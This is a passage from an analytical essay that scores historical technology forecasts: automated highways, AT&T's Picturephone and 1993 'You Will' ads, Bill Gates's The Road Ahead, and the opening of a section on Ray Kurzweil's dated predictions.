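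Evans argues that these forecasts kept failing for reasons that have little to do with electronics. Most drivers want to control their own cars. Private cars have tyres of different ages and pressures, and a patch of oil or ice can change a road's grip within yards. Warnings don't work well either, because a driver crashes only about once in 12 years. Frequent alarms will annoy people, and an alarm that sounds once a year will mean nothing to them. If electronics had been the obstacle, he says, progress since the 1930s would have removed it long ago.

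His point about tyres is strongest at high speed. Suppose the car in front has good tyres on dry road and can brake at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, while the car behind has worn tyres or is on a wet patch and can brake at only 0.5 times. Even if both start braking at the same instant, the second car needs about 63 feet more to stop at 50 mph, 141 feet more at 75 mph and 251 feet more at 100 mph, because the difference grows with the square of the speed. Bel Geddes put 150 feet between vehicles in his 50 mph lane. That gap would be enough at 50 mph and barely enough at 75 mph, but about 100 feet too short at 100 mph.

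But Evans is arguing against cars that travel a few feet apart, and Bel Geddes's 150 feet at 50 mph is a gap of about two seconds, roughly what driving instructors recommend. Cars can now keep such a gap by themselves. Adaptive cruise control, which reached American cars around 2000, measures the distance to the car ahead, often by radar, and slows down when necessary. American Scientist's *The Road Ahead* (2016) describes it slowing a car from 65 mph to 55 so smoothly that the driver notices only when everyone else is overtaking. Many drivers are evidently willing to let the car control the gap when they can take back control. The article also says that drivers soon get used to warning beeps and vibrations, and a car that brakes by itself doesn't need the driver to interpret a warning.

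Electronics mattered more than Evans allows. The experts Appel consulted in 1969 expected a central computer to control the traffic, and none foresaw a cheap computer inside each car. Promises of fully driverless cars since 2012 depend on these in-car computers.

Adaptive cruise control also works without special equipment in other cars or in the road. Bel Geddes wrote that his devices would have to be compulsory for all cars and "would do no good just here and there", and the roads needed equipment too. GM's head of research told Appel that everyone would have to agree on one system before anybody built the first mile. In 1997 a group led by a GM manager ran automated cars over magnets set into 7.6 miles of motorway near San Diego. The $11 million test went well, but it did not lead to a road for daily use. In 2014 the Department of Transportation announced a plan to require radio links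 between all cars, but the requirement never took effect.

A driver can buy adaptive cruise control without waiting for anyone else, as families could with the washing machine. In 2017 GM began to sell a Cadillac that steers itself on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, which Bel Geddes had predicted cars would do by 1960. The car needs no equipment in the road, but the driver still has to watch the road.

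## AT&T's Picturephone and its "You Will" advertisements

AT&T told Americans twice in 25 years that they would soon see the people they telephoned. Around 1970 it gave numbers and dates for this prediction because it was about to sell a video telephone, the Picturephone. In 1993 its "You Will" television advertisements showed video calls among many other scenes of future life, without numbers or dates. The Picturephone is now a standard example of a failed product, while people still share the advertisements as an example of foresight.

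### From public booths to Pittsburgh

AT&T's engineers demonstrated a two-way video call between two buildings in New York in 1930, but the company did not offer a product until more than three decades later. It showed the Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair, where visitors could use it to call Disneyland, and that June it opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. *Video phones finding niche after 40 years in development* (Moyers, 1997) reports that a three-minute call cost $16 between Washington and New York and $27 between New York and Chicago. The more expensive call would cost well over $200 in today's money. According to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*, only about 70 people tried the booths in the first six months, and AT&T had removed them by 1968.

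The office version of the Picturephone had a black-and-white screen about five inches square. It showed 30 frames a second, each with about 250 lines, roughly half as many as a television picture of the time. The picture needed more than 300 times the bandwidth of an ordinary call, so each set used three pairs of wires instead of one, with equipment about every mile to correct the signal. To send the picture more than six miles, the network had to convert it to digital form, at 6.3 million bits a second.

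AT&T tested 41 Picturephone sets in the Pittsburgh and New York offices of Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, in 1969. On 30 June 1970 the mayor of Pittsburgh made the first public call, to the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa. Alvino Young (2020) notes in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* that the two men were about a block apart. The paid service began the next day with eight companies. According to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020), the service was also supposed to launch in New York, but the city's telephone network wasn't good enough.

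The first Picturephone set on a line cost $160 a month (about $1,100 in 2020 money), including 30 minutes of calls. Each extra set on the line added $50 a month, and each extra minute cost 25 cents. AT&T had spent about $500 million on development.

### The forecasts and the sales

In 1968, AT&T's chairman, H. I. Romnes, said the Picturephone would be in "very considerable use within less than ten years", according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Gizmodo's *Face-to-Face Telephones on the Way (New York Times, 1968)*. The following year, Julius Molnar, executive vice president of AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, went further in *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the Bell Labs magazine. He predicted that before the turn of the century Picturephone would "displace today's means of communication", as the telephone had displaced the letter and the telegram. He also expected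 it to make many shopping and business trips unnecessary and dense cities less needed, and he hoped city traffic would stop getting worse.

Accounts of AT&T's sales forecast for the Picturephone differ. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* gives 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets in 25 cities by 1975 and a million by 1980. AT&T's own later history, quoted in BizTech (2017), is the most authoritative of the three and gives 100,000 sets by 1975. The company may have issued both 1975 figures at different times. A. Michael Noll, who had worked at AT&T, wrote in 1992 only that the company had expected sales in the "tens of thousands".

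The accounts agree that AT&T's forecast was for 1980, but some leave out its hedging. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T as saying that with "perhaps one million sets" in use, the service "may be a billion dollar business". The Early Television Foundation's *Bell Systems Picturephones* says executives "confidently predicted" a million. Mullins's rule against "may" would exclude AT&T's sentence from the score.

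The forecast of a billion dollars a year from a million sets works out to about $83 a month per set. That fits the 1970 prices if the average customer took about three sets, one at $160 a month and two at $50. In Chicago, where the service opened after Pittsburgh, customers averaged 3.6 sets. So the assumptions about price and sets per customer were reasonable, and the error was in the number of customers.

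Molnar himself reported that error in a March 1972 speech, saying the launches had "hardly been howling successes". Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research* quotes the speech from Jon Gertner's history of Bell Labs. After a year and a half, Pittsburgh had eight paying customers with 30 sets. Chicago had 46 customers with 166 sets and another 128 on order, but only after a hard sales campaign and a 50% discount. Chicago peaked at 453 sets in early 1973, and AT&T gave up selling the service that year. With Pittsburgh's 30 or so, the total was a little under 500, so the 1975 forecast was about 100 times too high if it was 50,000 and about 200 times too high if it was 100,000.

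| Claim | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Very considerable use" within ten years | 1968 | False. AT&T gave up in the fifth year. |
| Displaces existing means of communication before 2000 | 1969 | False in 2000, and people still make voice calls and write messages. |
| 50,000 or 100,000 sets by 1975 | About 1970 | False. Fewer than 500 at the peak. |
| "Perhaps" a million sets by 1980 | About 1970 | False |
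| "Eventually" a normal way for people to communicate | 1971 | True of video calls by the 2010s, on other companies' devices |

### Price, too few people to call, or no wish to be seen?

Noll, who had designed the Picturephone booth in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and later did market research at AT&T, argued in 1992 that the reasons for the Picturephone's failure "had little to do with either technology or cost". In *Anatomy of a failure* and a newspaper article of the same year, he held that people didn't want the product. He argued that a voice call did what they needed, and that the picture spoiled its intimacy, made them worry about their appearance and kept them sitting in front of the camera.

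His evidence included an informal poll of his lecture audiences, which NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* reprints. Some people raised a hand when he asked whether they would like to see the person they were calling, but very few did when he asked whether they would like to be seen. Several said they would pay extra not to have the service. At Bell Labs, the engineer Rudi Kompfner put a photograph of himself, looking attentive, in front of his Picturephone so that he could walk around during calls.

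Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, replied that Noll "overstates the case". They cited recent trials in which people kept using video phones, and expected the main use at home to be routine social calls. They were right, so Noll's claim that people don't want video calls is wrong as a general statement. Picturephone customers could already choose between a picture call and an ordinary one, by pressing the # button or leaving it out. But the service cost $160 a month in 1970, while video calling now comes free with phones that people have bought for other reasons.

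Price seems to have held the Picturephone back, though AT&T had asked about it in advance. At the World's Fair, its researchers interviewed 700 people who had tried the Picturephone, and a majority saw a need for one in their business. Among business customers, 29% were interested even at $60 to $80 a month. AT&T then launched at twice that price. The Chicago discount, if it applied to Pittsburgh's rate, brought the first set down to $80, but only 46 customers signed up. People who say they are interested at a given price often don't buy at it, so the survey would have been a poor guide even if AT&T had kept to its price range.

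It isn't clear that the survey was favourable. A company report called the reaction "generally favorable", but Moyers writes that most people didn't like the Picturephone. Ericsson's *The dream of the videophone* says the same in such similar words that both probably rely on one earlier account. People may well have liked the idea but disliked the bulky set and its small picture. Noll thought that market research in a large company gets distorted once senior managers have committed to a product. Molnar may also have trusted his own experience too much. He based his optimism partly on colleagues who used the Picturephone every day between Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters, and who had plenty of people to call and didn't have to pay for the service.

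A Picturephone subscriber in Pittsburgh could see the users of at most 29 other sets, some of them down the corridor, while an ordinary telephone reached about 120 million others across the country. Bell Labs had expected the first buyers to be large companies with offices in several cities, whose executives had the most to gain from seeing each other without travelling. But the 1970 service had no long-distance calls, so it could not connect those offices. The Westinghouse trial did link two cities, and Bell Labs described its users as enthusiastic.

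These explanations reinforce each other, because a high price keeps the number of users low, and having few users makes any price hard to justify. Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* describes how services usually escape this problem by reaching a critical mass of users, beyond which growth sustains itself. Fax machines had several false starts before they reached it. AT&T needed tens of thousands of customers to pay more than the service was yet worth to them, and a monthly fee of $160 discouraged them from doing so.

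AT&T was sometimes too pessimistic. A study it commissioned in 1971 found no market for mobile phones "at any price". In the 1980s, according to Carey and Elton, the consultancy McKinsey reportedly forecast 900,000 American subscribers by 2000, and AT&T left the business partly on that advice. The actual number was over 100 million, and AT&T later spent $16 billion to get back in.

In *Picturephone and the information age: The social meaning of failure* (2003), the historian Kenneth Lipartito objects to treating the Picturephone as a simple failure and stresses what AT&T was trying to build. Nearly every household already had a telephone, so the company wanted a second revolution of the same size and planned one network for voice, data, text and pictures. A bold project can fail, he writes, and "others continue along the same road". This is a fair defence of the engineers, since the set could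 display a computer's output and Alcoa used it to look up company information. One blog post, *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), goes too far in concluding from Lipartito's article that the Picturephone was the precursor of the Internet, which grew out of a computer network that the US Defense Department paid for. Lipartito's argument also doesn't defend AT&T's sales forecasts, which were wrong whether or not the idea was good.

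### How video calling finally spread

AT&T tried again in January 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, a colour set for the home that worked on an ordinary telephone line and cost $1,499. "The time is right. The price is right. The technology is right," said Robert Kavner, the executive in charge. *The Videophone*, an assessment by Ackerman, Chen and colleagues from April 1992, reported that the picture ran at no more than ten frames a second, falling to two at the sharpest setting. The set sent 19,200 bits a second, about 1/330 of the rate of the digital Picturephone signal. Compression had improved enormously since 1970, but not enough to make up the difference.

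AT&T cut the phone's price to about $1,000 in January 1993, but Tech Monitor reported that sales hardly rose. The company withdrew the phone by 1995. Businesses were buying some video equipment by then. Greenberg's *Video Telecom Gets More Buyer-Friendly* lists 1995 sales of 45,700 desktop video units and 9,600 conferencing units, still far short of what AT&T had hoped for in 1980.

Skype, a program for free calls over the Internet, added video around the end of 2005. Broadband connections and built-in webcams were already spreading for other reasons, so the extra cost of a video call fell to almost nothing. Apple put FaceTime on the iPhone 4 in 2010. Mullins's 30% margin would have extended Molnar's deadline from 2000 to about 2009, so even a lenient scorer would have judged the prediction a year before FaceTime came out.

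The pandemic of 2020 then moved meetings, school lessons and family visits onto video within weeks. By April 2021, 81% of American adults had made a video call since the pandemic began, according to a Pew Research Center survey. TeleGeography, a telecoms research company, counted about 6 billion monthly users of communication apps such as WhatsApp in September 2024. *Before FaceTime*, by TeleGeography's Miller, gives a projection of 1.3 trillion minutes of cross-border calls on such apps in 2024, against 305 billion on ordinary telephone networks. Neither figure separates video from voice, so they show the size of the market but not how often people use video.

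Molnar's claims about the technology's effects have proved less accurate than his claim about the technology itself. Americans drove about two and a half times as many miles in 2000 as in 1970. Video meetings have replaced many business trips and commutes since 2020, 50 years after he wrote, but traffic jams remain.

### A verdict depends on its date

Observers have assessed the videophone at almost every stage, and they disagree. At a 1989 MIT forum marking 25 years of the Picturephone, the consultant Elliot Gold said videoconferencing had arrived and had grown faster than predicted (Kosloff, 1989, *Videoconferencing*). In 1995 *Wired* wrote of "convincing sociological reasons why no one wants a videophone", in a passage kept in Elon University's archive of old predictions.

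The subtitle of the Invention & Technology article calls Picturephone the technology of the future and adds, "always has been, always will be". The article is undated but probably comes from the early 2000s, since it describes a wireless model of 2000 as a flop and Internet video calls as a niche for homesick expatriates in Silicon Valley. It was accurate about the market at the time, but the subtitle's prediction failed, as video calls became ordinary within about a decade. Digital Trends declared the idea vindicated on the fiftieth anniversary of the Pittsburgh launch, which fell during the pandemic.

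The critics, like AT&T, wrongly assumed that people's behaviour would stay the same when the price, the picture quality and the number of other users changed. A 1994 forecast by the New York consultant Mark Stahlman, in the same Elon University archive, was more accurate. He expected videophones to become part of everyday family life, and thought that people worried about their appearance would use the technology to alter their images, as they now can with video apps that blur backgrounds and smooth skin.

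### The "You Will" advertisements

In each 1993 advertisement, the actor Tom Selleck asked whether viewers had ever done a few unfamiliar things, then promised "you will" and named AT&T as the company that would make them possible. The table covers the activities in the best-known advertisements. The dates are approximate because nobody has carefully tracked most of these habits.

| Act shown | When it became common | Who supplied it, and how |
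|---|---|---|
| Getting driving directions from a screen in the car | Late 2000s | Garmin and TomTom, then Google on phones |
| Paying a toll without stopping | About 2000 | Toll authorities, with a tag in the car much as shown |
| Sending a fax from the beach | About 2010 | Apple, Google and others, as email and messages from a phone |
| Buying concert tickets from a cash machine | Early 2000s | Ticketmaster and others, through websites |
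| Making a video call home from a phone booth | 2010s | Skype, Apple and others, on people's own devices |
| Joining a work meeting from the beach | 2020 | Zoom, Microsoft and others, on laptops |
| Taking a call on a wristwatch | Late 2010s, for a minority | Apple and Samsung |
| Opening a door by voice | Not yet common | Lock makers, who mostly sell keypads and phone apps instead |
| Reading a library book from thousands of miles away | About 2010 | Amazon, Google and libraries, as e-books |
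| Watching any film at once | Early 2010s | Netflix and cable companies |
| Carrying a medical history on a card | Not in that form | Hospitals, through websites and phone apps |

Nine of the 11 acts are now routine for many people, and six of those look much as they did on screen. The advertisers got the other three wrong in the same way, by tying an errand that people wanted to do to a machine of the early 1990s. A fax needs a fax machine at the other end, a ticket from a cash machine requires a trip to the machine, and a phone booth has to be near the person who wants to say goodnight to a child. Once people carried a connected computer, they needed none of the three. KQED describes the predictions as "all slightly askew".

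Some of the activities in the advertisements were not hard to foresee. Drivers in Texas were already paying tolls with electronic tags in 1993, and New York's electronic toll system began that year. AT&T was selling a videophone while the advertisements ran, but it sold badly.

Gizmodo's *AT&T Predicts Future Technologies in 1993, Doesn’t Deliver Them* quotes a reader who said that nearly all the predicted technologies arrived but "none of them came from AT&T". The reader is right about the devices, although AT&T did sell a tablet that could send faxes, the EO Personal Communicator, before dropping it in 1994. The comment is a little harsh about the network, because a company called AT&T was the only American carrier for the iPhone until 2011. That company was really SBC, though, a regional telephone company that had bought AT&T in 2005 and taken its name.

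The advertisements didn't explicitly claim that life would be better, but their sunny beaches implied it. KQED reporter Peter Jon Shuler questioned that idea in a 1993 story, "Techno Slaves". The forecaster Paul Saffo warned him that the "anytime, anyplace office" could become the "every time, everyplace office". A professor in the story dreaded the red lights on her new voicemail system, and 25 years later she told KQED that smartphones had left people always on call. People can now work from the beach, as AT&T showed, but many have found it hard to get away from work there.

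### What the two visions can say about specificity

The Picturephone forecast and the "You Will" advertisements differ in too many ways to show that AT&T was wrong when it was specific and right when it was vague. By 1993 digital networks, personal computers and mobile phones were all on sale, while in 1970 AT&T was trying to send video over copper wires laid for voice. The Picturephone forecast also concerned one product, while the advertisers could make predictions about a dozen. AT&T needed a number in 1970 to decide how much equipment to build, but a number would only have weakened an advertisement for the company as a whole.

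The advertisements also made some specific predictions, which failed. They named AT&T as the supplier of everything and showed particular machines. They left out the date, the price and the share of people who would use the technology, which are the details that made the Picturephone forecast fail.

AT&T has a different explanation for the success of "You Will". In WIRED's *25 Years Ago, AT&T Predicted the Future We’re Living Now* (2018), an article published as partner content, the company says the predictions "weren't guesswork" because they drew on research at Bell Labs. That research probably did help AT&T predict what would become possible. But the Picturephone also came from Bell Labs, which Molnar helped run. AT&T knew from the laboratory's work that video calls would work, but learned very little from it about when people would pay for them.

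Two people at Bell Labs made predictions about Picturephone less than two years apart. Molnar wrote in 1969 that it would displace other means of communication before 2000. In the foreword to *The Picturephone System* (1971), a special issue of AT&T's technical journal, Jack Baird wrote that it was not unreasonable to expect Picturephone to become "eventually" an accepted, normal way to communicate. Baird's prediction has come true, if other companies' video calls count, but Molnar's has not. Nothing suggests that Baird knew more than Molnar, but he made a weaker claim and gave no date.

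Because AT&T had forecast a figure for 1975, Molnar could see by March 1972 that 30 sets in Pittsburgh were far short of it, and the company stopped selling the service the following year. Baird's version, with no date beyond "eventually", would still have looked sound, so it would have been useless to anyone deciding whether to keep spending.

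## Bill Gates's "The Road Ahead", 1995

Bill Gates was running Microsoft, the largest seller of software for personal computers, when he published *The Road Ahead* in November 1995. He wrote it with Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and the journalist Peter Rinearson. Gates wanted to explain the coming computer networks to people outside the industry. According to the technology news site GeekWire (2025), he thought of his mother as the typical reader. The book quickly became the best-selling nonfiction title in the United States. In the foreword, Gates guessed that in ten years people would find his correct predictions obvious and his wrong ones funny.

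### A highway with room for Microsoft

Gates wrote about the "information highway", a network that he expected to reach most homes and offices. It would carry signals both ways, like the telephone, and have the capacity of cable television, so that several screens in one house could show different programmes at once. He thought of the internet as a step towards it. *The thoughts of Chairman Bill* (Cohen, 1995) quotes his forecast that the internet would be "subsumed within the real information highway". Gizmodo's *Bill Gates* quotes a 2010 assessment by Tom McNichol of The Atlantic, who found the World Wide Web mentioned on only four of the book's 286 pages.

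According to Cohen, Microsoft was spending $100 million a year on the highway and planned to do so for five years. It hoped that people would reach the highway through MSN, its online service. Gates expected the highway to develop much as the personal computer industry had, where Microsoft came to supply the operating system for most machines. In an extract that Elon University keeps, he described a contest, already under way, to supply the highway's software platform. The internet had no such platform for one company to control, because it ran on open standards that nobody owned.

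Gates had changed his mind about the internet before the book went on sale. In a memo that May, he called it "the most important single development" in years, according to Wired's *May 26, 1995*. The memo is among the internal Microsoft memos that the programmer Dan Luu later judged unusually accurate. For the 1996 paperback, Gates and Rinearson went over every sentence, rewrote whole chapters and added 20,000 words.

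McNichol judged the highway prediction wrong. Gizmodo thought he might have read Gates too literally, which is a fair criticism as far as capacity goes, since a family can now stream several films at once over one connection. But Gates was wrong about how it would happen. He expected the highway to rely on Asynchronous Transfer Mode, a way of sending voice, video and data in small packets of equal size. Telephone companies used it for years, but the internet's own protocols became the standard, and the internet absorbed the telephone and cable networks instead of being absorbed into a larger network.

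### Thirteen claims, scored for 2015 and 2026

Near the end of the hardback, in a passage preserved by Elon University, Gates wrote that "virtually everything I've talked about" would be "broadly available" in developed countries within 20 years, or by 2015. He said the hardware would be installed by then and the rest would depend on what people did with it. He also admitted that he would certainly be wrong about which applications people would adopt quickly.

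| Claim | Kind | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer the size of a wallet handles messages, maps, photos and games | Capability | True | True |
| It costs about as much as a camera, with the best at $1,000 or more | Adoption | True | True |
| Computers can make out any spoken sentence (by 2005) | Capability | True, some years late | True |
| Software agents learn a user's habits as a human assistant would | Capability | False | Largely true |
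| Viewers choose any film or programme from a long list | Adoption | True | True |
| People pay in shops, and send a child five dollars, with digital money | Adoption | Partly true. The services existed, but few Americans used a phone to pay in shops. | True |
| Public kiosks are everywhere and replace pay phones and cash machines | Adoption | False | False |
| Viewers pause *Top Gun* and buy Tom Cruise's sunglasses | Use | False | Partly true. A few services offer it. |
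| Customers watch the florist arrange their bouquet | Use | False | False |
| Companies need fewer offices | Use | Mostly false | True of many employers |
| Companies are often smaller | Effect | False | False |
| Cities shrink | Effect | False | False |
| Advertisers target households without violating anyone's privacy | Effect | False | False |

Four of the 13 claims were true in 2015, one was partly true and eight were false or mostly false, so Gates was wrong about "virtually everything". By 2026, seven were true. Six were true by 2021, the deadline Gates would have under Mullins's 30% margin, because the pandemic had made paying by phone and working from home ordinary. The list is not a random sample, so the totals mean less than the pattern across types of claim. By 2026, six of the seven claims about capability and adoption had come true, but none of the three about effects had.

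Gates's most successful prediction was the "wallet PC". He wrote that it would store photographs, show the user's position by satellite, warn of traffic and answer spoken questions, such as where to find the closest open Chinese restaurant. The Marginalian's *The New Swiss Army Knife* reprints these passages as a description of the iPhone, which Apple released 12 years later. About two in three American adults owned a smartphone in 2015, and about nine in ten do now. Gates's predicted price of $1,000 was also close, although that is more than $2,000 in today's money, so a very good phone now costs less than he expected.

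The wallet PC was less original than it looks, because in 1994 IBM had started selling a touchscreen phone that could send email and faxes. Gates foresaw that such a device would become good and cheap enough for nearly everyone. Quartz attributes his success to reasoning from the falling size and cost of processors, which he knew as well as anyone.

Gates should have applied the same reasoning to kiosks. He wrote that people who weren't carrying a wallet PC would use public terminals, as common as drinking fountains, to read messages and buy tickets. In 1993 he had expected many of the new services to appear on kiosks first and reach homes later. In an anniversary video, transcribed in VoiceTube's *The Road Ahead, 25 years later* (2021), he said the only kiosk left was the cash machine, and that it would go too. He was exaggerating, since airports and burger restaurants have plenty of kiosks.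 But hardly anyone needs one to read messages, because almost everybody carries a wallet PC, which was his best prediction.

Shopping from a film requires studios to label the items on screen and shops to stock them, and most viewers would rather watch the film. A florist needs only a phone and a stand to let customers watch the work. Gates wrote that customers would "be able to" watch, which sounds like a claim about what would be possible, and in that sense it has been true for years. But he presented it as something shoppers would want, and florists have had little reason to provide it.

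### Offices, companies and cities

Gates reported that more than 7 million Americans were already telecommuting in 1994. He predicted substantial shifts within ten years in how and where people worked and where they chose to live, but he expected the full change to take decades, because most people stay comfortable with what they learn early. The longer timescale was more accurate. Voyles puts the share of telecommuters at 9% in 1995. By 2015 Gallup found that 37% of American workers had telecommuted at some time, but on average only about two days a month. Americans now work about a quarter of their paid days from home. Most of the tools existed before 2020, but managers and staff didn't use them all at once until the pandemic forced them to.

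Gates also expected the highway to make companies smaller, because they could easily hire outside experts when they needed them. Instead, the share of American private-sector jobs at firms with 500 or more employees rose from about 47% in 1995 to about 53% in 2015. Gates mainly considered how cheap communication makes it easier to hire a consultant in another city, but it also makes it easier to manage 1,000 branches from one headquarters.

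Gates predicted only that cities "may be downsized", and gave no date beyond "in the longer run". In his 2020 review of the book, which Thurrott's *Bill Gates Looks Back on "The Road Ahead"* summarises, he accepted that cities had not changed as he expected. If anything, living in them had become harder to afford. He thought the pandemic might still make him partly right.

Gates described an advertising system in which a restaurant chain would learn only how many middle-income families with small children had received its advertisement. Engineers could have built this, and some have built similar systems. But advertisers would pay more to know who the families were, and companies soon found that they could track individuals from site to site and sell what they learned.

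### What the authors regret

In the 2020 review, Gates wrote that he had been "too optimistic about some things", such as software agents, while others had happened faster or more dramatically than he imagined. Social networks also surprised him. GeekWire quotes him as saying that he "didn't anticipate how much people would choose to filter out different perspectives".

GeekWire's 2025 review was more favourable. Its writer called the vision "essentially on the mark" and attributed most of the misses more to human behaviour than to technology. That is true of the florist and of a scheme to let people check which vending machine has their favourite soda. The failure of agents, which mattered more than these amusing misses, doesn't fit, because in 2015 the software couldn't do the job. Kiosks don't fit either, because a better machine replaced them.

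Rinearson regretted that the book had described only the benefits of letting anyone reach an audience. "I don't think we thought enough about how that might be corrosive or negative," he told GeekWire. The last chapter came close to this concern. It covers privacy, lost jobs and social isolation, and warns that the network could let people "scatter ourselves into a million mediated communities", but neither he nor Gates foresaw how many people would choose to do so.

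Frank Rich wrote in The New York Times in December 1995 that Gates "merely raises" the troubling issues and "professes optimism". A month later, Route Fifty's *Gates is determined not to miss the next wave* (1996) noted that Gates had asked whether an online service is like a publisher, which is responsible for what it prints, or like a telephone company, which isn't responsible for crank callers. It complained that he made little effort to answer. Governments and social media companies have since argued about that question.

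### Too pessimistic about artificial intelligence

Gates believed that programs would eventually "recreate some elements of human intelligence", but added, "I don't think it's likely to happen in my lifetime." He doubted it because every earlier prediction of a major advance in artificial intelligence had been too optimistic. Programs had recreated some elements of human intelligence by the time he was 70. GeekWire quotes him calling AI "the biggest technological advance in my lifetime".

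Gates argued from the record of missed forecasts, which was reasonable in 1995. But the missed dates showed only that the forecasters had been impatient. They were weak evidence about the next 40 years, roughly how long Gates, then 40, could expect to live. He was more careful on television that autumn. Benzinga reports that he told the talk-show host David Letterman that making a computer think was "a very tough problem" and that nobody knew when it would happen.

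Gates thought software with some elements of human intelligence was unlikely before his death, but he also promised agents by 2015 that would need them. In a passage held by Elon University, he wrote that software would learn what a user needs "in pretty much the same way a human assistant does", like a new employee who gradually picks up how the boss likes things done. Working out who "should know about this" memo, for example, takes some elements of human intelligence. In his 2023 post *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, Gates wrote that agents had "only recently become practical because of advances in AI".

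Gates set a new deadline in that post. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote that software was "still pretty dumb" but that this would "change completely" within five years. Edison also set a second deadline after missing his first, and missed that one too. Gates has a much better chance of meeting his, because GeekWire reported in early 2025 that Microsoft, Salesforce and many other companies were already deploying agents for businesses.

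Gates predicted that people who found a "humanized" computer creepy would come to like it once they tried it. Microsoft had an interest in this prediction, because in March 1995 it had released Bob, a program in which cartoon characters helped the user. Bob flopped, and users mocked its successor, the animated paper clip Clippy, until Microsoft dropped it. People now talk to chatbots every day, which suggests that Gates was right and that users had disliked Bob and Clippy because they were unhelpful, not because they were humanized.

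Since the book, Gates has come to expect AI to have larger effects, and sooner. In 2015, the year by which the book's predictions were due to come true, he said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", Silicon UK reported. He told CNN in 2025 that AI was improving "at a rate that surprises me", according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 he told GeekWire that he used to think people would have to worry about losing control of AI only "many years from now", but was no longer convinced. He now expects "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment unless governments intervene, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

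AT&T was similarly too pessimistic about mobile phones. Both companies underestimated a technology that was not yet part of their main business, so a builder's financial interest doesn't always make its forecasts more optimistic.

### The 15 predictions of 1999

Gates published a second book, *Business @ the Speed of Thought*, in 1999. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 15 predictions Bill Gates made in 1999* compares a list of undated predictions from it with the world of 2017. The list came from the blog of Markus Kirjonen, a business student who found the predictions eerily prescient, so an admirer chose them and may have reworded them.

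The record looks excellent at first. About 13 of the 15 predictions are now ordinary, including price-comparison sites, pocket devices for news and business, paying bills online, cameras that show who is at the door, and advertisements matched to a person's purchases. The other two have only partly come true. One is a "personal companion" that connects all of a user's devices and sends them data on what the user has bought, and the other is software that recommends people for a project team.

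However, early versions of at least ten of the 15 were already running in 1999. Shoppers could compare prices on several sites, job seekers could search on Monster, and DoubleClick was selling targeted advertisements. People had been forming online groups around shared interests since the first Usenet discussion boards in 1980. Gates's own company, Microsoft, had founded the travel site Expedia in 1996 and in 1997 had bought WebTV, which put web pages on television sets.

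Most of the list would probably score 2 on Arb's difficulty scale, where 1 means that a prediction was already generally known. Gates deserves some credit even for these, because he predicted that services used by a minority would become normal for most people. Many well-informed people doubted this, and many companies offering such services went bankrupt within three years. He deserves more credit for the pocket device, which in 1999 existed only in clumsy forms. The hardest prediction on the list was the personal companion, which was the same idea as the agent in *The Road Ahead* and was still unfinished when the World Economic Forum checked 18 years later.

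### Right about the device, wrong about the maker

The passages on the wallet PC name no manufacturer, but the name shows that Gates had a small personal computer in mind. According to GeekWire, Microsoft at first tried to shrink the personal computer, and by the time it changed its approach, Apple and Google were on their way to dominating the market. "We call it a phone, not a computer," Rinearson said. Similarly, according to Quartz, Gates expected cable and telephone companies to deliver video on demand, but Netflix, which didn't exist in 1995, did the most to make it common.

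Part of the explanation is that a prediction about a device comes true whoever makes it, so it is much safer than a prediction about the maker, even for a forecaster who knows the industry well. Suppose five companies each have an independent 30% chance of making a successful pocket computer. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, while the chance for any particular company is 30%. This also helps to explain AT&T's "You Will" advertisements, which were right about most of the devices but usually wrong about the supplier.

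The other part of the explanation is that an established company has a product to protect. Microsoft was selling software for pocket computers by 1996 and for phones several years before the iPhone. Its designers kept the menus and small controls of Windows because Windows was what the company knew how to make and sell, whereas Apple designed the iPhone's screen for fingers. Steve Jobs's line that "real artists ship", which The Marginalian uses to explain why Gates predicted the iPhone but failed to create it, therefore doesn't fit Microsoft.

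Gates had seen this danger. In the third chapter, according to Route Fifty, he listed once-successful leaders who faltered, including Kenneth Olsen of the computer maker Digital Equipment and the founder of Wang Laboratories, and he was determined to avoid their "negative spiral". He avoided it with the internet, rewriting his book and reorganising his company within about a year, but failed to do so with phones. In 2019 he described letting Google's Android take the place Microsoft could have had as his greatest mistake.

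## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor who built machines that read printed pages aloud to blind people, and later developed and sold speech recognition systems. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has a chapter each on 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, written in the present tense. Unlike Bill Gates, who had set one deadline for almost everything in *The Road Ahead*, Kurzweil made more than a hundred statements about 2009 and another hundred or so about 2019, covering schools, meetings, phone calls, medicine and sex.

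Because Kurzweil dated his predictions, other people could check them. Published scores of his record range from 94%, his own first count, to 7%, from the programmer Dan Luu.

### From computing power to daily life

While still in high school, Kurzweil wrote software that composed music, and he later invented the first scanner that could read any typeface, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil says he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, because he thought most inventions fail by reaching the market too early or too late, even though they work.

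Kurzweil collected data on the price and capacity of technologies. He found smooth exponential curves, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals, for computing, data transmission and later gene sequencing. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. He doesn't claim that it can predict which company or technical standard will win, or that it applies to products that don't process information, such as razors.

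Kurzweil's argument about 2019 starts from his 1999 claims that computers were about a million times simpler than the human brain and that their speed was doubling every 12 months. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, so 20 years at that rate would close the gap.

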